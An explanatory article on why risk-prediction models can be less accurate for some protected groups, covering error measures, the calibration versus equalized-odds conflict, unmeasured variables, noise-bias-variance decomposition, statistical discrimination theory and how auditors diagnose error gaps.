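# Unmeasured variables, unequal accuracy and discrimination in risk prediction

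## Risk prediction, protected groups and measures of error

A risk model estimates how likely an event is for a particular person, such as a patient dying in hospital, a borrower defaulting or a defendant being arrested again. Hospitals, banks and courts use these estimates to decide whom to monitor, lend to or detain. The estimates can be less accurate for one group than for another, and one possible reason is that nobody recorded the variables that would have predicted the outcome in the worse-served group. Much of the difficulty of the subject lies in getting from the technical question of what causes unequal accuracy to the moral and legal question of whether it amounts to discrimination.

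### From covariates to a decision

Hospital mortality will serve as a running example. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) trained a model to predict which adult intensive care patients would die in hospital. They used clinical notes from the first 48 hours of intensive care for 25,879 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The model's inputs were statistics on how often each of 10,000 words occurred in a patient's notes. These inputs are covariates, which are measured variables about a person that the model may use to predict. The outcome, Y, is 1 if the patient dies in hospital and 0 otherwise.

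The model uses the covariates to compute a score between 0 and 1, which should equal the probability of death. A threshold turns the score into a yes or a no, and the hospital might, for instance, monitor everyone above the threshold more closely. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in the textbook chapter *Classification*, show that if a false alarm is as bad as a missed case, the best threshold is one half. In intensive care a missed death is presumably worse than an unnecessary check, so a hospital would want a lower threshold.

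A protected attribute, written A, is a group membership, such as race or sex, that must not be a basis for discrimination. US law protects race, sex, religion, disability status and place of birth, among others. Chen and colleagues compared five self-reported ethnic groups and left ethnicity out of the model's inputs. Leaving out a protected attribute doesn't make a model's errors equal across groups. It often doesn't hide the attribute either, because a model can reconstruct it from enough covariates that each correlate weakly with group membership.

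### Counting errors in two groups

Suppose a hospital uses a model to score 1,000 patients in each of two groups, labelled 0 and 1. To keep the arithmetic short, the model gives only two scores, 10% and 60%. The hospital flags every patient who scores above 50%.

| | Group 0: died | Group 0: survived | Group 1: died | Group 1: survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 10% (not flagged) | 80 | 720 | 60 | 540 |
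| Score 60% (flagged) | 120 | 80 | 240 | 160 |
| All patients | 200 | 800 | 300 | 700 |

The base rate, meaning the share of a group that has the outcome, is 20% in group 0 and 30% in group 1.

A false positive is a flagged patient who survives, and the false positive rate is the share of *survivors* whom the hospital flags. A false negative is an unflagged patient who dies, and the false negative rate is the share of *deaths* that the hospital failed to flag. "Positive" means only that Y = 1, however bad the event is. In much of the lending literature, Y = 1 means that the loan is repaid, so the labels may be reversed from one paper to another. The zero-one loss is the share of all patients who are false positives or false negatives. These three measures depend on the threshold, but the mean squared error does not. It is the average, over the group, of the squared difference between each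 patient's score and outcome. A patient who scored 10% and died contributes 0.9² = 0.81, and one who scored 10% and survived contributes 0.1² = 0.01.

| Measure | Group 0 | Group 1 | Error gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 80/800 = 10% | 160/700 ≈ 23% | 13 points |
| False negative rate | 80/200 = 40% | 60/300 = 20% | 20 points |
| Zero-one loss | 160/1,000 = 16% | 220/1,000 = 22% | 6 points |
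| Mean squared error | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

An error gap is the difference between two groups in a stated measure of error. Which group has the higher error can depend on the measure. Group 1 has the higher error on three of the measures above, yet the model misses a far larger share of the deaths in group 0. This also happens in real data. When Chen and colleagues used US census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, men had the higher false positive rate (11% against 3%) and women had the higher false negative rate (45% against 39%, though the margins of error overlap).

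Whether the gap in false negatives or the gap in false positives does the harm depends on what happens to the people flagged. If flagged patients get extra care, a patient who is a false negative misses that care. If flagged defendants get longer sentences, wrongly flagged defendants are harmed. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, notes that courts also use some reoffending risk scores to direct help to people with high scores.

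### Calibration and equalized odds

The debate over which comparison between groups matters centers on two criteria. The first, calibration within groups, requires scores to match outcome rates in each group separately, so that about 30% of the people given a risk of 30% have the outcome. The model in the table meets this requirement exactly. Of the patients with a score of 10%, one in ten dies in either group (80 of 800 in group 0, 60 of 600 in group 1), and of those with a score of 60%, six in ten die (120 of 200, 240 of 400). But a score can be calibrated without distinguishing between patients in the same group. If a hospital gave everyone in group 0 a score of 20% and everyone in group 1 a score of 30%, which are the groups' overall death rates, the score would be perfectly calibrated.

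*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed the other criterion, equalized odds. A yes-or-no prediction satisfies it if the false positive and false negative rates are each equal across groups, so the prediction may depend on group membership only through the outcome. Hardt and colleagues stress that a perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds, but it can fail the older requirement that a hospital flag equal shares of both groups. The model in the table fails equalized odds, with gaps of 13 and 20 points in the two error rates.

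### Why the two criteria conflict

This failure occurs whenever base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, and Chouldechova independently proved that under those conditions no score can be calibrated in both groups and also have equal error rates. The two proofs use slightly different conditions. Kleinberg and colleagues require that people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups, and that people who do not have it also receive the same average score in both groups. Chouldechova uses a threshold to flag people and replaces calibration with predictive parity, which requires that the flagged people in each group have the outcome at the same rate. Calibration implies predictive parity when there are only two possible scores, as in the table, but not necessarily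 when there are more.

The argument from averages takes a few lines. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *x* the average score of those who die and *y* the average score of those who survive. In a calibrated group the average score overall must equal the base rate, so

$$p = p\,x + (1-p)\,y, \qquad\text{which rearranges to}\qquad \frac{y}{1-x} = \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If two groups share the same *x* and *y*, the left side is the same for both, but the right side differs whenever their base rates do. The only exception is perfect prediction, where *x* = 1 and *y* = 0. In the table, survivors have an average score of 15% in group 0 and about 21% in group 1, while patients who die average 40% and 50%. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version, in which nearly meeting all the conditions requires either nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

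Chouldechova's route is an identity that any table of counts satisfies. Write FPR and FNR for the two error rates and PPV for the share of flagged people who have the outcome. Then

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

PPV is 60% in both groups here. If the hospital matched group 1's false negative rate to group 0's 40% while keeping PPV at 60%, the identity implies that group 1's false positive rate would be about 17%, still above group 0's 10%.

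The result became famous through COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. As Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) recount in *The Pokémon Theorem*, journalists at ProPublica found in 2016 that the score's false positive rate was almost twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones. The developer, Northpointe, replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate regardless of race. Both claims were correct. In the data that ProPublica released, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and Chouldechova showed that with base rates like these, predictive parity forces some gap in the error rates. Researchers on educational and employment testing had found the same kind of conflict in the 1960s and 1970s.

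*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) shows how large the conflict must be for any score that is calibrated over the population as a whole. The identity adds three weighted gaps: the difference between the groups' average scores among people who have the outcome, the same difference among people who do not, and the difference between the groups' outcome rates at equal scores. The sum always equals the overall mean squared error multiplied by the difference between group 1's share of the people with the outcome and its share of the people without it. In the table the overall error is 0.135, and group 1 makes up 300 of the 500 deaths and 700 of the 1,500 survivors, so the sum is 0.135 × (0.600 − 0.467) = 0.018. The model is calibrated in both groups, so the third gap is zero and the whole sum comes from the differences in average score. Changing the scores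 without making them more accurate can only move the 0.018 from one gap to another, whereas halving the mean squared error would halve it. The weighted gaps can be positive or negative and may cancel, so a small sum does not by itself mean small gaps. Accuracy and fairness therefore improve together more often than talk of a trade-off suggests, which is one reason to look for missing predictors before adjusting a model's outputs.

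Some philosophers and computer scientists think the result matters less than its fame suggests. Green and Hu, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, object that calling a conflict between statistics an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". A longer list of statistics would not settle the matter either. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that whenever two groups' data differ at all, a model can pass any finite list of such comparisons and still fail another.

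Unequal base rates also leave much of the difference in error rates unexplained. In the mortality data, Hispanic and Black patients died at similar rates, 10.3% and 10.9%, but the model's error rates for them were very different.

### Causal graphs

Two hospitals could both produce the counts in the table for different reasons. At the first, patients in group 1 live farther away and arrive later in their illness, and the delay raises their risk of dying. At the second, staff attend less carefully to group 1 patients after admission. Every measure above is the same at both hospitals, because each depends only on the outcome, the score and the group. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria "oblivious" and prove that no oblivious test can distinguish certain situations that people would judge differently. Describing how the two hospitals differ requires causal claims.

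A causal graph does this with variables and arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. The first hospital's graph contains the chain

group → distance from hospital → delay before admission → death.

Distance and delay are mediators, variables through which group membership (A) affects the outcome. A variable is a descendant of A if it can be reached from A by following arrows forward, so distance, delay and death are all descendants here. Age would not be a descendant of A if no such path led to it.

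A common cause is a variable that affects two others. Severe illness, for example, leads doctors to order more blood tests and makes death more likely. Tests and deaths will therefore be correlated in the records even if the tests have no effect on the patient.

Variables in the graph may be observed or unobserved. If the hospital never recorded the delay before admission, delay still belongs in the graph as an unmeasured predictive variable, one that would improve the prediction but is absent from the data. If nobody recorded severity, it would be an unmeasured confounder of tests and death, an unobserved common cause of the two. An unmeasured predictive variable makes the model less accurate, an unmeasured confounder misleads anyone who tries to infer causes from the data, and a single variable can cause both problems.

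Hospital records are observational data, collected while doctors and patients act as they normally do. In an experiment, a researcher sets a variable's value. Randomly assigning extra blood tests, for example, would remove the arrow from severity to tests, and any difference in deaths beyond chance would be an effect of the tests. Researchers cannot randomly assign ethnicity, and most risk models are built from observational data, so the arrows in a graph usually rest on assumption and expert knowledge.

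How an error gap between groups should be interpreted depends on causal assumptions. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible model will generally perform differently across groups whose circumstances differ, and that evaluators can anticipate the difference from the causal structure. They advise evaluators to state their causal assumptions alongside the figures for each group.

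### "Discrimination" by stipulation

Chen and colleagues define the "level of discrimination" as the error gap. To separate such gaps into bias, variance and noise, they assume that the differences they observe are discriminatory, though they grant that in some domains such differences may not count as discrimination. They point to causal inference, and specifically to *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017), for deciding which sources of unequal accuracy introduce unfairness.

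Kusner and colleagues, however, define fairness for a prediction. Roughly, a prediction is fair to a person if it would have had the same distribution had that person belonged to another group. They state that the definition does not depend on how good the predictor is. A hospital that gave all 2,000 patients in the table the same score of 25% would satisfy it, since no one's score would depend on anything, yet the gap in mean squared error between the groups would widen from 0.03 to 0.05. A criterion for fair predictions is therefore not yet a criterion for fair differences in accuracy, and the step from one to the other needs examination.

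## How an unmeasured variable produces an error gap

Judging whether a difference in accuracy is unfair requires knowing what caused it. An unmeasured variable can cause such a difference even when a hospital has plenty of data and uses it perfectly.

### A worked example

A hypothetical hospital treats two groups of 3,200 patients each. In each group, 30% die in hospital and 25% have a marker X, such as an abnormal blood test, which is the only covariate. In group 0 the risk of death is 90% with the marker and 10% without it. In group 1 it is 60% with the marker and 20% without it. (The death rates match because 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10% = 30% and 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%.) The hospital knows all four risks exactly and flags anyone whose risk is above 50%, which in both groups means anyone with the marker.

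| | Group 0: died | Group 0: survived | Group 1: died | Group 1: survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With X (flagged) | 720 | 80 | 480 | 320 |
| Without X (not flagged) | 240 | 2,160 | 480 | 1,920 |
| All patients | 960 | 2,240 | 960 | 2,240 |

The hospital makes 320 mistakes in group 0 and 800 in group 1. The base rates are equal, so the conflict between calibration and equal error rates can't explain the gap.

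Now suppose that a second variable, U, affects risk in group 1, and the hospital starts to record it. Of the 800 group 1 patients with the marker, 500 have a 90% risk given U and 300 have a 10% risk. Their deaths total 450 + 30 = 480, the same 60% as before. Of the 2,400 without the marker, 300 have a 90% risk and 2,100 have a 10% risk, so their deaths total 270 + 210 = 480, the same 20% as before. The old rule therefore flagged 300 low-risk patients and missed 300 high-risk ones. Using U, the hospital flags only the 500 + 300 = 800 patients at 90% risk. Of those, 720 die and 80 survive, and of the other 2,400, 240 die and 2,160 survive, exactly as in group 0.

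| Measure | Group 0 | Group 1, X only | Group 1, X and U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one loss | 320/3,200 = 10% | 800/3,200 = 25% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 240/960 = 25% | 480/960 = 50% | 25% |
| False positive rate | 80/2,240 ≈ 3.6% | 320/2,240 ≈ 14.3% | 3.6% |
| Mean squared error | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

In the last row, a patient with risk *p* who receives the score *p* contributes *p*(1 − *p*) to the squared error on average. For group 1 with X only, the average squared error is 0.25 × 0.24 + 0.75 × 0.16 = 0.18. Every gap in the table disappears, although the hospital has not collected data on more patients or changed its prediction method.

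### Noise, bias and variance

Real hospitals don't know the true risks, so some of their error comes from learning. Chen and colleagues separate the sources with a decomposition that builds on Domingos (2000), in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition for Zero-One and Squared Loss*. Imagine drawing many training sets of the same size from the same population and training the same algorithm on each. For a person with covariates *x* in group *a*, two reference points matter. The optimal prediction is the one with the smallest expected error, given *x* and *a*. The main prediction is the typical output of the trained models, meaning their average for squared error and their majority vote for zero-one loss. The three components are then:

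- **Noise**: the expected error of the optimal prediction against the actual outcome. No algorithm that uses only these covariates can remove it.
- **Bias**: the error of the main prediction relative to the optimal prediction. A straight line fitted to a curved relationship has bias however many people it learns from.
- **Variance**: the average error of the individual trained models relative to the main prediction. It is large when different samples lead to very different models.

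Averaging each component over the members of a group gives

$$\text{error}_a = N_a + B_a + V_a, \qquad \text{gap} = \left|(N_0-N_1)+(B_0-B_1)+(V_0-V_1)\right|.$$

In the worked example the hospital knows the risks, so bias and variance are zero and the entire gap of 0.09 in mean squared error is a difference in noise. If the hospital instead left out group membership and fitted one model to both groups, the model would give carriers of the marker a score of 75% and everyone else 15%, the averages of the two groups' risks. Those scores are off by 15 points for carriers and 5 points for the rest, which adds a bias of 0.25 × 0.15² + 0.75 × 0.05² = 0.0075 to each group's error. The errors become 0.0975 and 0.1875, and the gap is still 0.09. If group 1's scores also varied across training sets with a standard deviation of 10 points, variance would add 0.01 to that group's error, and the gap would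 be 0.10.

Chen and colleagues interpret noise as the effect of unobserved variables, which may interact with the observed ones. Group 1's noise is 0.18, of which 0.09 remains even when the hospital knows U. The other 0.09 comes from the spread of true risks among patients with the same X, and measuring U removes it.

Their Proposition 1 states what follows for fairness. If the noise differs between the groups, no model can have a zero gap in expectation unless it gains additional information or has more bias or variance than the optimal predictor. The proof is short. Setting the gap to zero and rearranging gives

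$$N_1 - N_0 = (B_0 - B_1) + (V_0 - V_1).$$

If the noise terms differ, the error gap can be zero only if at least one group has some bias or variance. The optimal predictor has neither, so its gap cannot be zero.

When group 1 has more noise, the two groups' errors can be equal only if group 0 has a greater sum of bias and variance. In the example, the hospital could equalize mean squared error by moving every group 0 score 30 points toward the middle, so that carriers get 60% instead of 90% and everyone else gets 40% instead of 10%. That adds 0.3² = 0.09 of bias and raises group 0's error to 0.18, the same as group 1's, but no one in group 1 gets a better prediction than before. Chen and colleagues write that most methods for ensuring fairness trade a difference in noise for one in bias or variance in this way. They consider the trade justified only when the model is already close to optimal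 and nobody can measure anything more.

The decomposition is simplest for squared error. For zero-one loss, the formula multiplies the noise at each point by a weight that depends on the algorithm. This weight is twice the probability that a trained model agrees with the optimal prediction, minus one. Suppose the optimal prediction for some patients is wrong 25% of the time, and the algorithm arrives at it from only 80% of training sets. The expected error is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.35. Of this, 0.20 is variance and only 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 is noise. With enough data the algorithm would always find the optimal prediction, and the noise term would rise to 0.25, though the patients had not changed. Two groups with identical Bayes error can therefore have different noise terms just because one of them is smaller. Variance has a weight of −1 where the majority vote across training sets differs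 from the optimal prediction, because a model that departs from the vote then makes the optimal prediction.

Despite this complication, the proposition's main lesson still holds for overall zero-one loss. No model's error in a group can fall below that group's Bayes error, so two groups with different Bayes errors can have equal error only if the model's error in the group with the lower Bayes error is higher than it could be.

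### A missing variable that shifts the average, and one that adds spread

Unmeasured variables can cause problems in two different ways, and the difference is clearest with a continuous outcome. Let Y be the number of days a patient stays in hospital, and let X be a covariate that has the same distribution in both groups and is unrelated to U. Group 1 makes up a fifth of the patients.

In the shifted-average case, Y = X + U, where U has variance 1 in both groups but averages 0 in group 0 and 1 in group 1.

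Y = X + U, where U averages 0 in both groups but is more spread out in group 1, with a variance of 4 compared with 1 in group 0.

With unlimited data, the best models have the following mean squared errors.

| Covariates in the model | Shifted average: group 0 / group 1 | Extra spread: group 0 / group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1.04 / 1.64 | 1 / 4 |
| X and group | 1 / 1 | 1 / 4 |
| X and U | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

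When the groups differ in average U, group membership predicts the outcome even among people with the same X. A model that uses X alone predicts X + 0.2 for everyone, so it is miscalibrated in both groups, with predictions that average 0.2 days too long for group 0 and 0.8 days too short for group 1. Adding group membership corrects the calibration and closes the gap, but only by predicting X + 1 for every member of group 1. A group 1 patient whose U is 0 then gets a prediction that is a day too long.

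The size of the error gap before this correction depends on the relative sizes of the groups. If the groups were equally large, the model would predict X + 0.5, which is on average half a day too high for one group and half a day too low for the other. The mean squared error would be 1.25 in both groups, so an auditor who compared only squared errors would miss the problem.

When U varies more in group 1, the best prediction is still X in both groups, and it is correct on average at every value of X. A calibration audit would find no problem, and adding group membership to the model would not change its predictions, but group 1's error is four times as large as group 0's. The same happens when U is equally variable in both groups but has a larger effect in one, as when Y = X + U in group 0 and Y = X + 2U in group 1. Only measuring U helps, and in this second case the model also needs group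 membership, because the effect of U depends on it.

Pfohl and colleagues include the case of a shifted average in what they call "outcome shift", where an unobserved cause of the outcome is distributed differently across groups. They show that under outcome shift, people with the same score have the same outcome rate in every group if the best model uses group membership, but not if it leaves it out.

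For a yes-or-no outcome, the two cases can't be separated so neatly, because a risk of *p* always has noise *p*(1 − *p*), and so the risk at a given X fixes the noise there. Extra spread can only appear by moving the measured risks toward the middle. In the worked example, group 1's unmeasured variable turned risks of 90% and 10% into apparent risks of 60% and 20%. Group membership therefore predicts death among people with the same X, but the direction depends on the marker. Carriers are 30 points less likely to die if they belong to group 1, and everyone else is 10 points more likely, which cancels out over the whole group. The model that left out group membership, and gave scores of 75% and 15%, was miscalibrated. Adding group membership would fix the calibration but leave all 800 mistakes in place.

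### The economics of statistical discrimination

Economists studied both cases in the 1970s, with employers instead of hospitals. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) defines statistical discrimination as using observable characteristics as a proxy for relevant ones the decision-maker cannot observe. The observable characteristic is typically race or sex, and the theory doesn't require hostility toward the group.

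The idea goes back to Phelps (1972), in *The statistical theory of racism and sexism*. The standard exposition comes from Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*. An employer wants to know a worker's skill *q* but has only a test score *s*, which equals skill plus random error. If skill and error both follow normal distributions, the best estimate of skill is

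$$\hat q = (1-\gamma)\,\alpha + \gamma\, s, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{skill})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{skill})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{error})},$$

where α is the average skill of the worker's group and γ is the reliability of the test. The less reliable the test, the more the estimate shrinks toward the group average.

In the first of Phelps's cases, the groups differ in average skill. If the averages are 50 and 40 and the test's reliability is 0.5 for both groups, two workers who each score 60, one from each group, get estimates of 55 and 50. In the second case, the averages are equal, but the test is less reliable for one group. If both averages are 50 and the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.5, a score of 70 leads to estimates of 66 and 60, while a score of 30 leads to estimates of 34 and 40. The hospital example is like the second case, because the worse-measured group's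 high risks are underrated and its low risks are overrated.

Phelps assumed that the test was more reliable for black workers. Aigner and Cain found this unappealing, partly because the Scholastic Aptitude Test predicted college grades less reliably for black students than for white ones. They also denied that either case was economic discrimination, which they defined as unequal pay for equal productivity. In the model, employers pay each worker according to the productivity they expect, and each group's average pay matches its average productivity. On this view, unequal information alone makes individuals' pay less accurate but doesn't make the group worse off.

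Two additions change that conclusion. If employers dislike risk, they pay less to workers whose skill they're less sure of, so the group with the less reliable test earns less on average despite being equally skilled. The other addition is a cutoff. Aigner and Cain give an extreme example in which a test is perfectly reliable for white workers and useless for black workers, and employers hire only people whose estimated skill is above the average. They hire half of the white workers and none of the black workers, though the two groups are equally skilled. Similarly, in the worked example, a hospital that knew each group's risks and raised its threshold to 70% would flag a quarter of group 0 and nobody in group 1, though 960 people in each group go on to die.

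Aigner and Cain themselves doubted that this explained much of the labor market. Black workers earned perhaps 10 to 30 percent less than white workers with the same schooling, a gap that seemed too large for risk aversion to explain. Large firms can absorb the risk of a bad hire, and competition should favor the least risk-averse employers. A large wage penalty should also create a market for tests better suited to the penalized group. By that last argument, somebody will eventually measure U if its absence costs enough. This is much less clear for hospitals or courts, which face weaker competition.

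The model also takes the groups' differences as given. According to the survey *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), the sociologists Mario Small and Devah Pager criticized economists' work for missing institutional and structural discrimination. Some economic models do let differences develop. Fang and Moro describe one by Lundberg and Startz (1983) in which workers decide how much to invest in their skills before they apply for jobs. If the test is less reliable for one group, its members get less reward for investing, so they invest less. The greater spread of test errors in that group then leads to a difference in average skills between groups that started with the same ability.

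*Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty* (Reich, 2021) applies Aigner and Cain's model to risk scores in lending. The score is the best available estimate of an applicant's ability to repay, and true ability equals the score plus an unobservable error. Applicants with a given score therefore have, on average, an ability equal to that score. But the expected score of an applicant with ability *a* is a weighted average of *a* and the group's mean, so it generally differs from *a*. With a weight of one half and group means of 40 and 50, two borrowers who both have an ability of 60 can expect scores of 50 and 55. The borrower from the lower-mean group is more likely to fall below the lender's cutoff.

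Leaving out group membership does not prevent the error gap. Reich used a US Census survey to predict whether people would pay their rent, mortgage and utilities, based on their assets, debts and monthly income two years earlier. At every cutoff, people with at most a high school education were less likely than better-educated people to be classified as creditworthy, even among those who went on to pay. Omitting more data can widen the gap, because greater uncertainty pulls scores further toward the group averages.

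### Noisy measurements and unlimited data

So far one group has usually had the worse information. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, prove that an error gap can arise without any such disadvantage. In their setup a true characteristic *z* determines the outcome exactly, through the same linear equation in both groups. The model has unlimited data, but only a measurement of *z* that contains random error. The size of this error is the same for everyone. (They call it feature noise. "Measurement error" avoids confusion with noise in the sense of Bayes error.)

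In one of their examples, the outcome equals *z*. Two-thirds of people belong to group 0, where *z* has mean 1 and variance 0.5. The rest belong to group 1, where *z* has mean 4 and variance 1. The measurement *x* equals *z* plus error with variance 1. Least squares fits the line 6/11 + (8/11)*x*. The slope is less than 1 because some of the variation in *x* is measurement error, so the line pulls predictions toward the overall mean of 2. Group 1's mean is further from 2, so its predictions are 0.55 too low on average, while group 0's are 0.27 too high. The mean squared error is 0.90 for group 1 and 0.64 for group 0.

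In general, for a single characteristic with true slope β, let λ be the measurement error's share of the total variance of *x*. Write Δμ for the difference between the groups' means of *z*, ΔVar for the difference between their variances, and P₁ and P₀ for their shares of the population. Without group membership in the model,

$$\text{gap in average underestimate} = |\lambda\beta\,\Delta\mu|, \qquad \text{gap in squared error} = \left|(\lambda\beta)^2\,\Delta\text{Var} - (P_1-P_0)(\lambda\beta\,\Delta\mu)^2\right|.$$

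The first formula depends on the groups' means. The second depends on their variances, and also on their means and sizes if the groups differ in both.

Adding group membership reduces the gap in average underestimates to zero. In the example it also reduces the mean squared errors to 0.34 and 0.52, so predictions improve for both groups and the gap between their errors shrinks from 0.26 to 0.18. The remaining gap comes from the difference in variance, which adjusting the group average can't remove. Giving each group its own slope would bring the errors down to about 0.33 and 0.50, the Bayes errors if everything follows a normal distribution. But two people with the same *z*, one from each group, now get predictions that differ by 1.8 on average. Khani and Liang call this counterfactual loss discrepancy, and it is zero when the model ignores group membership. Under these conditions, a designer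 who knows only *x* and the group must accept either a systematic error against a group or different predictions for people with the same *z*.

An unmeasured variable is the limiting case of a variable measured with error, as that error becomes infinite. If it was the only predictor, a model without group membership can at best predict the overall average for everyone. A model with group membership predicts each group's average, and the gap in mean squared error between the groups equals the difference in their outcome variances.

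Khani and Liang also added artificial measurement error to real datasets. In data on crime rates in about 2,000 US communities, where the two racial groupings had very different means and variances, the gap in squared error grew as they added more measurement error. In data on law students' grades, men and women had similar means and variances, and the gap between them did not grow. These datasets don't satisfy the theorems' assumptions, so the results suggest the mechanism is fairly robust, though Khani and Liang tested only three datasets.

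If the groups' means converge, the average underestimate of a model that doesn't use group membership immediately becomes equal across groups. A model that does use it keeps predicting the old difference until new data outweighs the old. After K new batches of data, each as large as the original, roughly 1/(K + 1) of the original discrepancy remains.

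## Telling a missing variable from small samples and poor models, and repairing the gap

The worked examples gave every patient's true risk, so it was easy to see how much of the gap came from the missing variable. An auditor of a real model has only the covariates, scores and outcomes of a sample of people. Chen and colleagues describe checks for tracing an error gap to variance, bias or noise. The right repair depends on the source, because more training data reduces variance and a more flexible model reduces bias, but only new variables can reduce noise.

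### The diagnostic procedure

The auditor should first check whether the gap could be due to chance in the test sample. Suppose a model errs on 16% of 2,000 test patients in group 0 and on 20% of 200 in group 1. The standard error of the difference is about 3 points, so a gap of 4 points could easily be chance.

If the gap is real, the auditor can estimate variance by drawing many training sets from the available data, fitting a model to each, and recording how much the predictions for the same person change from one model to the next. If they change more in group 1 than in group 0, variance is contributing to the gap.

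The next check is a learning curve for each group, which plots error against the number of training cases. Chen and colleagues assume that once there is enough data, the error in group *a* follows an inverse power law,

$$\text{error}_a(n_a) = \alpha_a\, n_a^{-\beta_a} + \delta_a,$$

where *n*ₐ is the number of training cases from the group. The first term shrinks as the data grow, and δₐ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Suppose α = 2 and β = 0.5 in both groups, but δ is 10% in group 0 and 15% in group 1. With 10,000 cases from group 0 and 1,000 from group 1, the errors are 12.0% and 21.3%. Unlimited data would remove 4.3 points of the 9.3-point gap and leave 5.

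Those 5 points could still be bias, which more data doesn't remove. Trying other kinds of model helps separate bias from noise. Noise is the same for every model that uses the same covariates, so when the gap differs between two such models, the difference must come from bias or variance. If several flexible models all level off at about the same gap, noise is the most likely cause.

The limit is also hard to estimate. The curves 0.10 + 2*n*^(−0.5) and 0.411*n*^(−0.134) both give an error of about 16% at 1,000 cases and 12% at 10,000, and they never differ by more than half a percentage point in between. But as the sample grows further, the first levels off at 10% while the second falls toward zero. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, curves fitted to smaller samples gave poor estimates of the true limits.

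Auditors can try to bound the noise directly, which is simple with few covariates. In the hospital with one yes-or-no marker, they would count deaths among patients with the marker and among those without it. With 20 yes-or-no covariates there are about a million possible combinations, so most patients match nobody else. With the 10,000 word frequencies in the mortality data, practically no two patients match, and a single death or survival reveals almost nothing about that patient's risk. Estimators therefore rely on similar people. One method predicts each person's outcome from their nearest neighbors in the data. With enough data, the error of a rule that copies the single nearest neighbor is between one and two times the noise, so the noise is between half that error and all of it. This method assumes that the neighbors are similar enough and that there is enough data. Without assumptions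 about how the data are distributed, no estimate of the noise is guaranteed to be close to the truth.

Finally, the auditor divides people into clusters, such as patients with the same kind of illness, and looks for clusters where the error gap is unusually large. If outcomes in such a cluster vary in ways the covariates don't explain, the cluster is a promising place to look for a new variable.

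### Three case studies from 2018

Chen and colleagues tried the procedure on income, mortality and book reviews. For income, they used census data on 32,561 people and a random forest that did not use sex as a covariate. The model had a higher false negative rate for women than for men (0.448 against 0.388). When the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 cases, the gap in false negative rates fell by 40%, so small samples had caused much of it. From the fitted curves, they estimated that this gap would be about 0.04 with unlimited data. The estimated gap in *false positive* rates with unlimited data was about 0.08, the same as in the full dataset, so more data would probably not have reduced it.

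The nearest-neighbor method put the noise between 0.10 and 0.19 for men and between 0.04 and 0.07 for women. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that noise may contribute substantially to the gap in zero-one loss, which was higher for men. But a second method put the noise at no more than 0.040 for men and 0.027 for women, below the first method's lower bounds, so at least one method was wrong. About 30% of the men and 10% of the women earned more than $50,000, so a model that predicted a low income for everyone would have those error rates. Compared with those rates, the nearest-neighbor bounds imply that the covariates removed a similar proportion of the error for both sexes. Men's greater noise is therefore not a sign that the census left out more about men, and it doesn't explain why the model missed more of the high-earning women.

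The clusters were more informative about women. Among managers and executives, 12% of the sample, the false negative rate was 0.157 for men and 0.412 for women. In all other occupations it was 0.461 and 0.543. Chen and colleagues suggest that the covariates may explain more of the variation in male managers' pay, and that finer job categories could help. This is plausible, but the gap could also arise because a smaller share of female managers earn more than $50,000. Their scores would then be lower, and more of the high earners among them would fall below the 50% threshold even if the covariates were equally informative about both sexes. To find out, someone would have to record the finer categories and see whether the gap closes.

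The intensive care study comes closest to finding a missing variable. Small samples can't explain the whole pattern of errors, because the model was most accurate for Hispanic patients, who were about 3% of the data, while white patients were 71%. Differences in death rates explain some of the pattern. Patients recorded as "Other" had the highest death rate (18.4%) and the highest error, and Hispanic patients had the lowest death rate and error.

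Chen and colleagues used a topic model to find clusters. The model groups words that tend to occur together into topics and estimates how much of each patient's notes belongs to each topic. For notes about cancer, the error rate ranged from 0.12 for Hispanic patients to 0.30 for the "Other" group, and for notes about heart disease it ranged from about 0.05 to 0.20. The learning curves for the cancer patients suggested that more training data would not reduce the error, so Chen and colleagues recommended collecting laboratory results and more detailed patient histories.

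Chen and colleagues did not test whether those variables would close the gap, and some of the pattern may be due to chance. In a topic about lymphoma, the order nearly reversed, with error rates of 35% for Hispanic patients and 14% for Black patients, compared with 12% and 25% in the cancer topic. The data included only 832 Hispanic patients, and the topic model spread them over 50 topics. The results were averaged over 50 random splits of the data, but every split drew on the same patients.

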